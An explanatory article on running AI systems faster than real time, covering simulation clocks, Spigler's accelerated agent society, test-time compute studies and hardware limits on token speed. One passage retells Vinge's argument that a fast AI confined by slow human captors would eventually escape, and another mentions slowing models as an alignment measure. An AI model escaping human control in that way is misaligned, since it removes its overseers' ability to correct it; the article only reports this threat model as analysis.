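# Running AI systems faster than real time, in simulation and on faster hardware

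## What it means to run an AI faster than real time

A program that moves to a computer ten times faster does the same work in a tenth of the time. If the program is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that reasons about problems, it can do as much thinking in one day on the faster machine as in ten days on the slower one, without any improvement to the program. In *The Temporal Singularity* (2018), Giacomo Spigler described this as a simple way to make an AI system more capable, and companies now sell this kind of speedup. Under Anthropic's *Fast mode*, for example, customers pay more for the same Claude model to produce text up to 2.5 times as fast, with no change to its intelligence or capabilities.

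Speeding up an AI agent doesn't speed up the things it acts on, so it still has to wait for them. An agent is a program that repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action and acts, such as a language model that writes code, runs it and reads the error messages. If an agent that thinks ten times faster orders a laboratory test that takes a day, it has the equivalent of ten days to think before the result arrives, and it may run out of useful things to think about on the first. Software can cause the same delay. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei defines "powerful AI" partly by its speed, roughly 10 to 100 times that of a human, but adds that it may be limited by the response time of the physical world or of the software it works with.

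Spigler expected the slow outside world to limit the agent even at moderate speed-ups, and so proposed giving it a simulated world to work in. A simulated world is a software environment in which an agent acts, such as a game, a physics simulation, or a computer system set up for it. Its clock is a number in a program, so whoever runs the program can advance the clock as fast as the hardware allows.

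### Clocks and speeds

Wall-clock time is the time measured by an ordinary clock outside the computer. A simulation that runs from nine to ten takes an hour of wall-clock time, however much simulated time passes. The real-time factor is the number of simulated seconds that pass in one simulated world per second of wall-clock time, so a driving simulator that simulates a ten-minute journey in one minute has a real-time factor of 10. A simulation runs faster than real time when its real-time factor is above 1.

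Reinforcement learning, the training of an agent by trial and error with a numerical reward for success, has relied on fast simulated worlds for years. For example, an agent learning the game Breakout begins by moving its paddle more or less at random, and training makes it more likely to repeat the choices that led to points. Much of the early work used games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced the software for these experiments, which imitates the console on a modern computer. The original console had a 1.19 MHz processor and 128 bytes of working memory, so the imitation can run much faster than the console did.

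Atari games run at 60 frames (single pictures) a second, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). According to Spigler, people play at 15 to 60 frames a second, while a learning agent on a regular desktop computer gets through thousands. At 3,000 frames a second, the real-time factor would be 50. *Learning to Play* puts the training in the original Atari experiments at 50 million frames, which last about nine and a half days at 60 frames a second and under five hours at 3,000.

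Researchers often run many simulated worlds side by side. Aggregate speed is the total for all of them: simulated seconds per wall-clock second, added up over every world. A hundred driving simulators that each run at exactly real time have an aggregate speed of 100, although none of them is faster than life. It matters which of the two numbers a published speed refers to. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUSimBench*, compared seven simulators for robot learning, and scored each by a total:

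steps per second = (number of worlds × steps in each world) ÷ wall-clock seconds taken

Each step in Zhang and colleagues' speed tests advanced a world by a hundredth of a second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4,096 worlds each take 1,000 such steps in 20 seconds. The formula gives about 205,000 steps a second, which is an aggregate speed of 2,048 times real time. But each world has advanced by only 10 simulated seconds in 20 real ones, so its real-time factor is one half. A learning algorithm that draws on all the worlds collects more than half an hour of experience every second, while an agent that had to live through a simulated year in one world would need two real years. Zhang and colleagues also timed only the physics, without drawing pictures, so a training run that must compute the agent's choices as well will be slower than their scores. Spigler did not specify whether the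 thousands of Atari frames came from one game or from several at once, so the factor of 50 above, based on 3,000 frames a second, is an upper limit on the speed of a single game.

Serial speed is how fast one line of thought advances when each step has to wait for the one before. In a language model, the step is the token, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long. One model writing 750 tokens a second produces as much text as fifteen copies writing 50 tokens a second each. After a minute, though, the single model has a chain of reasoning 45,000 tokens long, while each copy has one of only 3,000.

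An agent and its world can run at different speeds. Dividing the agent's speedup by the world's gives the amount of thinking the agent can do per second of its world's time, relative to before. An agent that thinks ten times faster in the real world, where the factor is 1, can do ten times as much thinking about each event. An agent that thinks at its old speed in a world with a factor of 10 can do a tenth as much. If both speed up tenfold, the ratio stays at 1, so the agent can do as much thinking in a day of its world's time as before, but that day takes 2.4 hours of wall-clock time. Unlike the real world, a simulated world can also pause between actions until the agent has chosen, which is how much game training works.

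### A society on a faster clock

Spigler proposed speeding up agents of human-level intelligence together with their simulated world. A group of these agents, or eventually a whole society, would live and work in the simulation, and people outside would collect the results. The smallest useful version would have to solve problems well enough to compete with teams of human experts. Using cleverer agents or more of them might achieve this, but speed alone could also be enough. Unlike most writing on superhuman AI, the proposal doesn't require agents to become more intelligent than people. Spigler thought that tens to hundreds of agents might be enough to start with, and that computers large enough to run them could exist within decades. The paper's title refers to a further step, in which the agents use their speed to design faster computers for themselves.

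We cannot make a perfect copy of our world, but Spigler thought the simulation would need one only if the agents must never discover that they are in a simulation. Keeping that secret would be hard, because agents need to know a great deal about the outside world to do science for it. Spigler suggested that the deception may be unnecessary. Without it, the simulation needs detail only where the work requires it, as in the engineering software that designers already use for part of their development before anyone builds a prototype.

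The agents would still depend on people and machines outside for maintenance, manufacturing and experimental data. For work that needs such data, Spigler described a cycle in which the agents work at high speed inside, people build prototypes and run experiments outside at the ordinary pace, and the results go back in for the next round. Some theoretical work, in mathematics or philosophy for instance, might go on for a long time without such contact. Spigler conceded that this dependence may cap the speed-up, but argued that even a fairly small speed-up would be worth having. That seems right, but the value of the scheme then depends on how often the agents have to stop and wait, which varies a great deal from one problem to another.

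The idea is older than Spigler's paper, which credits the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge with the idea of an AI whose "mind clock" runs much faster than its creator's. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used it to argue against locking a powerful AI away. He compared the AI to a person shut in a house, with only a thin data connection to captors who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner would surely find a way out, and at that ratio ten of the prisoner's years take the captors about five minutes. Vinge called such a mind "weak superhumanity" and distinguished it from a mind of a better kind. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life.

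The warning in the dog example applies to acceleration in general, because speed multiplies whatever ability a system already has. The Atari experiments are a small example. According to *Learning to Play*, the agents of 2013 had fast practice in six games. They beat an expert human at Breakout, Enduro and Pong, but fell far short of human play at Seaquest, Q\*bert and Space Invaders, which require longer-term strategies. Later agents did much better, with changes to the algorithms as well as longer training. The objection doesn't apply to Spigler's proposal, but only because the proposal starts with agents that are already as able as people.

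Spigler also credits two other writers who looked at whole populations. Ray Solomonoff wrote in 1985 about an exponentially growing number of artificial minds, and Marcus Hutter wrote in 2012 about how a virtual society would look from inside and from outside. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Hutter co-wrote, returns to that society. It says that as the society speeds up, the only change its members notice may be that the physical world slows down tremendously.

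The usual name for a fast mind, speed superintelligence, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Such a mind can do what a human mind does, but faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a brain detailed enough to think as the brain does. In a passage that Milan quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, Bostrom supposes that an emulation running 10,000 times faster than the original brain would need only seconds to get through a book and half a day to produce a doctoral thesis. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day of just under nine hours. Bostrom also writes that if a friend dropped a teacup, a mind running at 10,000 times normal speed would see it sink towards the carpet over several hours, though for a fall of one metre the figure is closer to an hour and a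 quarter. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, suggests that such a mind could cope with so slow a world by being very tiny or by being virtual. The virtual mind is close to Spigler's accelerated society.

Bostrom's speedup factors are illustrations. His example of a millennium of thought in one working day is not evidence of whether anyone can build such a machine, or whether its thinking would be useful without contact with the world.

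### Thinking faster, gathering experience faster, running more copies

A claim that an AI system works "a hundred times faster than people" can mean that it thinks faster, that it gathers experience faster, or that more copies of it are working. Writers often confuse these meanings.

Thinking faster means a higher serial speed, so that the same chain of reasoning finishes sooner. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service for a small group of customers that runs the language model GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times faster than the standard service, at up to 750 tokens a second. Cerebras (2026), which supplies the hardware, states that the model keeps the same architecture, weights (the numbers fixed by training), numerical precision and reasoning settings, which makes this a clear example of the same program on a faster machine. Both speed figures are maximums, and they cover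 only the writing of tokens, so they don't show how much sooner a whole task finishes. Anthropic likewise says that its own fast mode speeds up output and is not meant to shorten the wait before the first token. OpenAI reports that its researchers, who commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning, are beginning to fit several rounds into a working day with the faster model.

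Gathering experience faster applies to training, as with the Atari agents and the simulated robots. The relevant measure is usually aggregate speed, because a learning algorithm can pool experience from thousands of separate simulations. The trained agent does not have to think any faster afterwards, so a robot can get the equivalent of several years of walking practice in a weekend and still walk at an ordinary speed.

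Running more copies of an AI system gets more work done at the same time. Digital systems have an unusual advantage over people here because, as Genewein and colleagues note, an operator can copy a system with everything it has learned, and start and stop the copies as needed. Among recent achievements, they mention that OpenAI's AI produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs in a form that a computer can check. Copies suit this kind of work because work on one problem does not have to finish before work on another begins.

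For some jobs, ten copies of an AI system are interchangeable with one copy running at ten times the speed, since both do the same amount of thinking in a day. *Superintelligence 5* describes three limits on copies: the task has to divide into pieces, the copies have to spend effort telling each other what they have found, and no single copy works faster than its own pace. For example, a person at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one. The post concludes more broadly that a fast system can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well. One objection is that a group contains people with different knowledge and approaches. The post's answer is that one fast system could try varied approaches in turn. This is true if the system can think of them, but speed doesn't help a system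 that makes the same mistake at every attempt.

Mixing up the three leads to poor comparisons. Genewein and colleagues observe that today's language models can take in several books in seconds, which already meets Bostrom's reading test for a mind running at 10,000 times human speed. That does not show that they reason 10,000 times faster than people, because a model reads the words of a text largely in parallel but generates its own reasoning one token at a time. Amodei's essay is similarly imprecise. It gives the speed of powerful AI as 10 to 100 times human speed, later as hundreds of times, and then, in the same sentence, as ten cognitive actions for each one of ours, all alongside a forecast of millions of copies. Readers cannot tell which number to use to estimate how long such a system would take to finish a particular piece of work.

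Fast models, fast simulated worlds and large numbers of copies all exist, but no one has yet combined them as Spigler proposed, into a society of human-level agents that does research in its own accelerated world. Spigler expected this to happen gradually, starting with the training of narrow agents in fast simulations, which was routine by 2018, and moving on to accelerated "childhoods" for more general agents, then to groups of agents and finally to societies.

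## Which problems gain from more thinking time

An agent that thinks faster in an unchanged world can spend more thought on each event, but it has no more events to think about. The extra thought keeps improving results for a long time on some problems and hardly helps on others. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) considered separately the effects of speeding up only the agent, only its world, or both.

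### The agent, its world, or both

An agent monitoring a chemical reactor might receive one temperature reading a minute. If it thinks at 50 tokens a second, it can use 3,000 tokens to think about each reading.

Suppose first that the reactor is simulated, and that it and the agent both run ten times faster. The agent still has 3,000 tokens for each reading, so it makes the same decisions as before, and an outside observer gets the results in a tenth of the time.

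If only the agent speeds up, it has 30,000 tokens for each reading. It can compare several explanations and check its arithmetic, so an observer sees better decisions. But for the agent, the readings now come ten times less often. Hutter describes such an agent as more reflective but deprived of information, and suspects that there is a limit to what anyone can do with limited information. For example, the agent can draw only so many conclusions from a single temperature before it has to wait for the next reading or go over the same one again.

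If only the simulated reactor speeds up, the agent has 300 tokens for each reading, the same as if the agent had been slowed down. It sees ten times as many readings per hour of wall-clock time, so it decides with more information and less reasoning. This can still be an improvement, as in Hutter's example of a worker who is held up by slow colleagues and would get more done if they were faster. The benefit ends when information arrives faster than the agent can use it.

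### Problems with a ceiling

Even an agent with all the information it needs can reach a point where more thinking doesn't help. In tic-tac-toe, a player who follows the right strategy never loses, and no amount of thought improves on that strategy. Programs can learn it by playing against themselves. Once they have, a computer a million times faster would let them play more games per second but wouldn't make them play better.

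Chess has a perfect strategy too. To follow it, a program would look at every legal move, every reply, every answer to that reply, and so on to the end of the game, then choose the move that does best against the opponent's best play. Hutter considers this method, called minimax search, out of reach in practice because it needs too much computation. More speed therefore brings a chess program closer to perfect play without getting it there. The improvements become smaller as the program gets closer, though a small advantage may still decide who wins.

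Practical chess programs search only part of the tree of possible moves and can give the best move found so far whenever they are stopped. Computer scientists call such a method an anytime algorithm, and its answer tends to improve the longer it runs. Running it faster therefore tends to give a better answer in the same time, whereas a program that adds up a column of figures only returns the same sum sooner. According to Hutter, some anytime algorithms would find the best possible answer to a well-defined search or planning problem given unlimited computation. On more realistic problems, usually ones that involve learning, they level off below the best answer.

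### Longer thinking as evidence about faster thinking

Most of the evidence on extra thinking comes from experiments that gave a program more time, not a faster machine. The two have the same effect if the problem doesn't change while the program works on it, which is true of a mathematics question but not of traffic at a road junction. If a model's accuracy on mathematics questions rises from 40% to 60% when it may write ten times as many tokens, then running it ten times faster under the old deadline should bring the same rise.

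*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested language model agents in three video games adapted to advance after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the model had finished thinking. The player crosses lanes of traffic in *Freeway*, eats apples without crashing in *Snake*, and prepares meals with a partner in *Overcooked*. If no move arrived in time, the player carried on in the same direction or stood idle. Each type of agent played 32 times in each setting and received a score between 0 and 1.

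A planning agent, which thought at length and then carried out a series of moves, scored 0.92 under the mildest time pressure, 32,000 tokens per step of the game, and 0.05 under the most severe, 4,000. In one game of *Snake* it hit a wall because its plan was for a position the snake had already left, and thinking for longer at the same speed would have made the plan even more out of date. A model that writes eight times as fast gets 32,000 tokens in the time a slower one needs for 4,000, so these scores also suggest how much speed can help when the world changes while the model thinks.

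A reactive agent, which had to answer within each step, withstood the time pressure, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. Wen and colleagues did better by running two models in parallel. One planned without interruption, while the other read the unfinished plan and chose each move in time. The pair scored 0.58 under the most severe time pressure. Running a second model can therefore provide some of the benefit of a faster model without any increase in speed.

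### What games show about search time

Chess has the longest record of how extra computation improves performance. On the Elo scale, chess's rating system, a player rated 200 points higher can expect to score about 76% in a match. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) examined computer chess from 1957 to 2019 and found that each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had planned its hardware using a similar figure of 200 points per tenfold increase in speed. Programmers also improved their methods over those six decades, so some of the 242 points may be due to better software.

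Playing a program against itself removes that doubt. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) did this with Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, in which players cannot see all of their opponent's pieces. In each match of 10,000 games, one copy had twice as long per move as the other. The copy with more time scored 56.4% when it had an eighth of a second against a sixteenth, and 52.3% when it had four seconds against two. The first doubling therefore added about 45 Elo points and the last about 16. The gains from all six doublings, a 64-fold increase in time, sum to roughly 200 points.

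A recent chess engine shows the same pattern from a much weaker start. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a neural network that plays at 1,658 Elo without search and at 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. That much search takes an estimated five seconds or less per move on a consumer graphics card. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points, much less than the early gains would have suggested.

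Computation during play can also make up for less training. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) trained AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, on the board game Hex, and found a simple relationship for how much computation during play could replace a given amount in training, and vice versa. Its explanation is that training has to prepare the program for every position it might meet, while a search during play only has to deal with the current one. A faster system can therefore make up for some of what it did not learn, at least in a game with complete and simple rules.

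### Reasoning models with larger budgets

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Their test-time compute, the computation used when someone runs the trained model, depends largely on how many tokens they write.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with far more tokens than usual. The models could use up to 30 million tokens and submit up to 999 answers per task. When the text grew too long, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on whether its answers were right, and five times without. The table compares the models' average scores at the usual and larger budgets.

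| Test | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
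| HealthBench (clinical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

The last column puts the five tests on one scale, assuming that each tenfold increase adds the same amount to the score. TerminalBench scores rose little, but the budget grew by only about a third, and all six models were still improving at the limit. HealthBench scores barely rose with 600 times as many tokens. The averages don't show the large differences between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on 12 problems.

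A model's performance can level off with more thinking time either because the model can't get further or because it has little left to solve. McFadyen and colleagues include results from a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, in which models could use up to 100 million tokens. Both the oldest model, Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 apparently couldn't get further, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving sooner than the later ones. The gain from speed therefore depends on the system as well as the problem, and a test on an older model may underestimate how much a newer one would gain.

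Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it was not. This feedback contains very little information, but the model could not have produced it by thinking.

In these results, a task counted as solved if any submitted answer was correct, so a curve could never go down. Other studies count only the final answer, and in some, more thinking made the results worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models of 32 billion parameters on 60 problems from a mathematics competition for American school students, using 32 budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. With 500 tokens, the models solved 28.2% and 24.8% of the problems. Accuracy rose with larger budgets up to 12,000 tokens, then fell. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found diminishing returns in every model family that lets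 users set the reasoning effort. At the highest setting, DeepSeek V4 Pro became less accurate on graduate-level science questions, and GPT-5.2 on programming problems. The suggested explanation is that a model that already has a good answer may go on to invent false alternatives or lose track of its instructions.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks designed to make models less accurate when they reason for longer. One tells the model that it has an apple and an orange, adds up to five irrelevant mathematical statements, and asks how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it did not reason at length, but its accuracy dropped to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. In a second task, the models had to predict grades from data that included misleading clues. Several did worse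 with more reasoning because they came to rely on those clues. A few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this, so the models needed more information for that task.

Longer reasoning may not be the cause of some of these falls in accuracy, since confusion may itself make a model write more. When Gema and colleagues put five distracting statements in the prompt and let models choose how long to think, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on the shortest of its five answers to each question to 30% on the longest. Accuracy did not fall this way when the researchers set the thinking budget themselves, or on ordinary arithmetic tests.

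Overthinking is also not an argument against faster hardware, because a fast model doesn't have to use all the time it has. If 12,000 tokens is the best length, a model that writes 50 tokens a second should stop after four minutes, and one that writes 750 should stop after 16 seconds.

### When the missing thing is information

Reasoning alone cannot answer some questions. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) asked 14 reasoning models factual questions without letting them look anything up. For most of the models, longer thinking did not reliably raise accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens for almost the same result. Several models also made more mistakes when they thought longer, because they began to answer questions they had previously declined. These questions accounted for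 95% of gpt-oss-20b's new errors on one test. In one case, the model's written reasoning went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure, with invented details as support.

Zhao and colleagues also proved that there is a limit. Let A be the correct answer to a question, M the trained model and R the response it finally gives. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. However long the model thinks, and however often it consults itself,

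I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M)

The reason is that everything the model writes comes from M, and processing M's output cannot add facts that M lacks. If there are m equally likely answers, it follows that

probability of error ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + log 2) ÷ log m

Suppose someone asks a model for a stranger's birthday, and the model's training included nothing about it. Then I(A; M) is zero, m is 365, and the formula gives an error probability of at least 88%. A guess would be wrong more than 99% of the time, so the bound is loose, but extra thinking time does not lower either number.

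The argument does not apply to every hard question. The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the problem itself, so a model that fails to solve it may have all the information it needs but not have worked out the consequences yet. Zhao and colleagues call such cases compute-limited, and others information-limited. They compared the two by testing GPT-5 mini, with and without a search tool, on questions whose answers are hard to find. With the tool, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without it, using nearly 20 times as many tokens left accuracy unchanged and produced more wrong answers. Hutter's analysis predicts this difference between a fast agent with a supply of information and one without.

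*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, examines how much outside information a whole project needs, using a fictional chamber from the animated series *Dragon Ball Z*. People inside the chamber live 365 times faster than everyone else, so a year passes for them during each day outside. The door opens only once a day, and nothing can go in or out between openings, so they must get through that year with only what they brought with them.

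Work gains most from the chamber when everything it needs can be brought in at the start. Gwern mentions long simulations of protein folding, in which each step depends on the one before, and financial research on stored market data. Programmers could fix a year's backlog of known bugs in a phone's operating system overnight, although people outside would still have to test and release the fixes. Mathematicians could work there too, but Gwern doubts that anyone would pay a premium to get most theorems sooner.

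Other projects start well and then get stuck. A researcher can read any number of stored papers about rats, but combining their results often requires asking the authors for data they left out. A company inside cannot release a prototype in the sixth month to see what customers think of it. A trial of a new drug on patients cannot take place inside at all. Wine would age a year every day, but this advantage does not carry over to simulated worlds, because software can age a model of wine only as accurately as someone has described the chemistry.

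Gwern concludes that people would find few important uses for the chamber, but that an AI system running 365 times faster would be much better off. It could stay connected to the internet, where a page that loads in a second would seem to take six minutes. It could switch to another task while it waited, or slow itself down, and it would not grow old. These advantages don't shorten the experiments, though. The work that has to happen outside would still limit how quickly the project could finish, a constraint engineers call Amdahl's law. Isolation can also harm the reasoning, since a group with no outside critics may spend months on a mistake.

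### The sped-up chimpanzee

A common objection is that speed does not make up for limited ability. A chimpanzee that thought a million times faster, or had a million years to think, would still not discover the theory of relativity. Vinge makes the same point with his example of a fast dog. It is hard to dispute for chimpanzees, because they have no language in which to state a theory or pass it on, and thinking faster would not give them one.

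The usual reply is that people are above some threshold and chimpanzees are below it. *Are human brains universal*, a forum post, agrees that people can solve problems that chimpanzees never will. But it questions whether a much more intelligent AI could solve problems that people never will, since the human brain may be "universal" in some sense. Similarly, a slow computer with enough memory can run any program that a fast one can, but it takes longer. If minds above the threshold are like this, speed can eventually make up for any difference between them.

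No one has shown that minds are like this. Even if they are, the reply only covers what a mind could do with unlimited time, and a laptop could in principle play perfect chess given unlimited time and memory. Anyone who plans a run needs to know how much extra speed makes up for a given lack of ability. The chess engine above also has a much smaller version, trained to imitate the full network. With 100,000 searches per move, the small network reached 2,873 Elo, about 240 points below the full network with a tenth as many searches. In the Hex experiments, extra search did make up for less training. But in both cases the weaker player already knew how to play, whereas the chimpanzee lacks the method altogether.

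*AI alignment via slow substrates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tried to test speed against ability in the strategy game *StarCraft II*. The language model GPT-3.5 Turbo, the stronger thinker, played through a text interface against the simple rule-based players built into the game. In earlier research, the model had won 11 of 20 games against the level 5 opponent, but the game had waited for its decisions. When the game didn't wait, the model won none. The author therefore switched to the weakest opponent, level 1, and delayed the model's replies, which normally took about six seconds. The model won ten games out of ten with no added delay, seven when replies took four times as long, two when they took five times as long, and none when they took six times as long.

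A weak but fast player can evidently beat a slower and more capable one in a game that doesn't pause for thinking. The size of the effect is less certain, partly because there were only ten games at each speed. A commenter on the same post pointed out that the model had never learned to play slowly. A good slow player would rely on automatic defences and long-term economic strength, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much delay must weaken a player. It also doesn't answer the chimpanzee objection, because the opponent won by reacting in time, using rules its programmers had given it, and did not discover anything by thinking for longer.

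### A test for a particular problem

Buyers can find out what is holding a system back before they pay for faster hardware. Suppose an agent keeps failing to find the causes of faults in a company's software. The company can run the agent at its present speed on a sample of old faults with known causes, giving it three and then ten times the usual number of tokens. The company should score the agent's final answer, because with new faults nobody will be there to pick the best of many attempts. *The Reasoning Tax* recommends a similar procedure for choosing a model's effort setting, which is to start at medium or high and go up only while the added accuracy is worth the cost.

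If the agent finds more causes when given more tokens, its performance is limited by reasoning, and a faster model should find just as many within the original deadline. Extra speed helps only up to the largest token budget at which accuracy was still rising.

If the extra tokens make no difference, the company can go back to the usual budget and give the agent information it lacked, such as the error logs from the customer's machine. If the results then improve, missing information was the limit, and the money is better spent on getting logs sooner. The larger token budget is worth trying again with the logs in place, since the agent may now have enough information to benefit from more thinking.

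If neither change helps, the limit is probably the method. The company can check by giving the same faults and logs to a different model, or to the same model with a debugging tool. If either finds the causes, running the original agent faster would have wasted money.

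## How fast a model can be made to think

A language model's writing speed usually depends more on how fast the chips can fetch the model's weights and pass results to one another than on how fast they can do arithmetic.

### One token at a time

A large language model's weights are arranged in layers, often around a hundred. To produce a token, the computer turns the text so far into lists of numbers and sends them through the layers in order, which is called a forward pass. In each layer, it multiplies the numbers by several large tables of weights (matrix multiplication), and no layer can start until the previous one has finished. The last layer gives a probability for every token the model could write next. The computer picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and starts again at the first layer.

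A model can read many tokens of a prompt in one pass because the whole prompt is available from the start. When it writes, it can't start on a token until it has chosen the one before.

Most AI models run on GPUs (graphics processing units), which keep the weights in separate memory chips next to the processor. The processor has to fetch the weights again for every new token, but once a weight has arrived, it can use it for many users' texts in the same pass. Engineers call this group of texts a batch. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, calculated the batch size at which the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching:

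batch size = bytes per weight × operations per second ÷ (2 × bytes read from memory per second)

The formula includes a 2 because each weight needs one multiplication and one addition. Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU, can perform about a thousand trillion operations a second on two-byte numbers and read 3.35 terabytes (trillion bytes) a second. For the H100, the formula gives a batch of about 300, so in the simplest case, with short texts, 300 users get their answers as fast as one user would alone.

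A second machine with its own copy of the model can serve another 300 users, but none of the 600 gets an answer sooner. To speed up a single answer, several chips have to work together on the same token, which is much harder. Likewise, running 300 copies of an agent is easier than running one copy 300 times faster.

### Gigahertz chips and 100-hertz neurons

A common argument that AI could think very fast compares the speeds of chips and brains. A GPU's clock ticks about a billion times a second (one gigahertz), while connections between brain cells typically fire 1 to 100 times a second. Dividing a billion by 100 suggests that AI could think ten million times faster than people.

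Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, calls this comparison misleading because a GPU finishes nothing useful in one tick. On the A100, the H100's predecessor, reading a number from the nearest memory on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. With other delays included, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second), or more than 6,000 ticks. One large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A model with 100 layers and two such multiplications per layer would need 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second.

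This figure assumes that the operator wants to use the chip efficiently, so it can be exceeded. If each of the 200 multiplications took only the minimum 4.5 microseconds, the model could write about 1,100 tokens a second, but most of the chip's arithmetic capacity would go unused.

Several people who replied to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* still expected very fast minds. One, an AI chip engineer, proposed a machine with a separate multiplier for every weight, so that it never has to fetch weights from memory. For a model with 175 billion weights, this would take about 310,000 times as many multipliers as an H100 has. The engineer estimated it could run one to two million times faster than the brain.

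One objection was that signals take time to cross a machine that large. A million billion multipliers packed as densely as on an H100 would cover about two square kilometres, and light can cross one kilometre only 300,000 times a second. In response, the engineer proposed dividing the machine into about 10,000 optically linked chips, with each group of chips handling one layer. The chips could then keep a fast clock, but signals between them would still take time. The engineer also doubted that anyone would build this machine, because the same silicon is worth more when many slower systems share it.

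Another reply compared the power a desktop processor gives off, about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, with the brain's 0.01 or so. The difference suggests that the brain's computations may be able to run at much higher power in silicon. But chips also seem to need more power for the same work. Erdil estimates that the brain does about as much computation as an H100 while using 20 watts, compared with the H100's 700. More power also does not by itself reduce the number of steps that have to happen in order.

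The most defensible reply was that AI will eventually do everything a good startup founder does, such as researching tax law or redesigning a prototype, 10 to 100 times faster, except where it has to wait for other people. This prediction no longer relied on the clock comparison. Erdil would probably accept that some AI system will reach such speeds on any given task, but not that the clock comparison is the reason.

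### The memory limit

A better estimate of a model's speed starts with its size. A GPU can keep only a tiny part of a large model on the processor itself, so it has to read all the weights from memory for each token. This sets a minimum:

time per token ≥ size of the model in bytes ÷ bytes read from memory per second

A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 billion bytes. At 3.35 terabytes a second, reading them takes about 42 milliseconds, so the model can write at most 24 tokens a second. A single H100 has only 80 billion bytes of memory, so in practice the model needs at least two. Storing each weight in one byte halves the reading time, but the rounding may make the model less accurate.

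If the model is divided evenly over eight chips, each chip reads an eighth of the weights, which takes 5.2 milliseconds and limits the speed to 191 tokens a second. But each chip has only part of the result of each multiplication, so the chips have to exchange their parts and add them up before continuing. Erdil counts four such exchanges per layer, or 320 per token for a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers.

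Erdil first estimates the delay with a simple model. A message between neighbouring chips takes about one microsecond. If N chips run the model, roughly √N of them take part in each exchange, and the data has to go around this group twice. An exchange therefore takes 2 × (√N − 1) microseconds, which gives:

time per token = layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√N − 1) + size of the model ÷ (N × memory speed of one chip)

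For the 70-billion-parameter model, the formula gives these speeds:

| Chips | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8 ms | 0 | 24 |
| 8 | 5.2 ms | 1.2 ms | 156 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 236 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

This model writes fastest on about 26 chips. Beyond that, each extra chip of the same kind adds more delay than it saves in reading from memory. Doubling the memory's speed also has a limited effect, which Erdil estimates as a reduction of only 20% or less in the time per token when the text is short.

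### Erdil's fuller model

Real chips are slower than this. In the fuller version of Erdil's model, starting each exchange takes 6.8 microseconds, starting each multiplication takes about 4, and the memory delivers only 75% of its advertised speed. With these values, the eight chips need about 7.0 milliseconds to read the weights, 2.9 to exchange results and 1.3 to start the multiplications. That is 11.1 milliseconds in total, or 90 tokens a second instead of 156. In general:

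time per token = communication and start-up delays + the larger of (bytes read ÷ total memory speed) and (operations ÷ total arithmetic speed)

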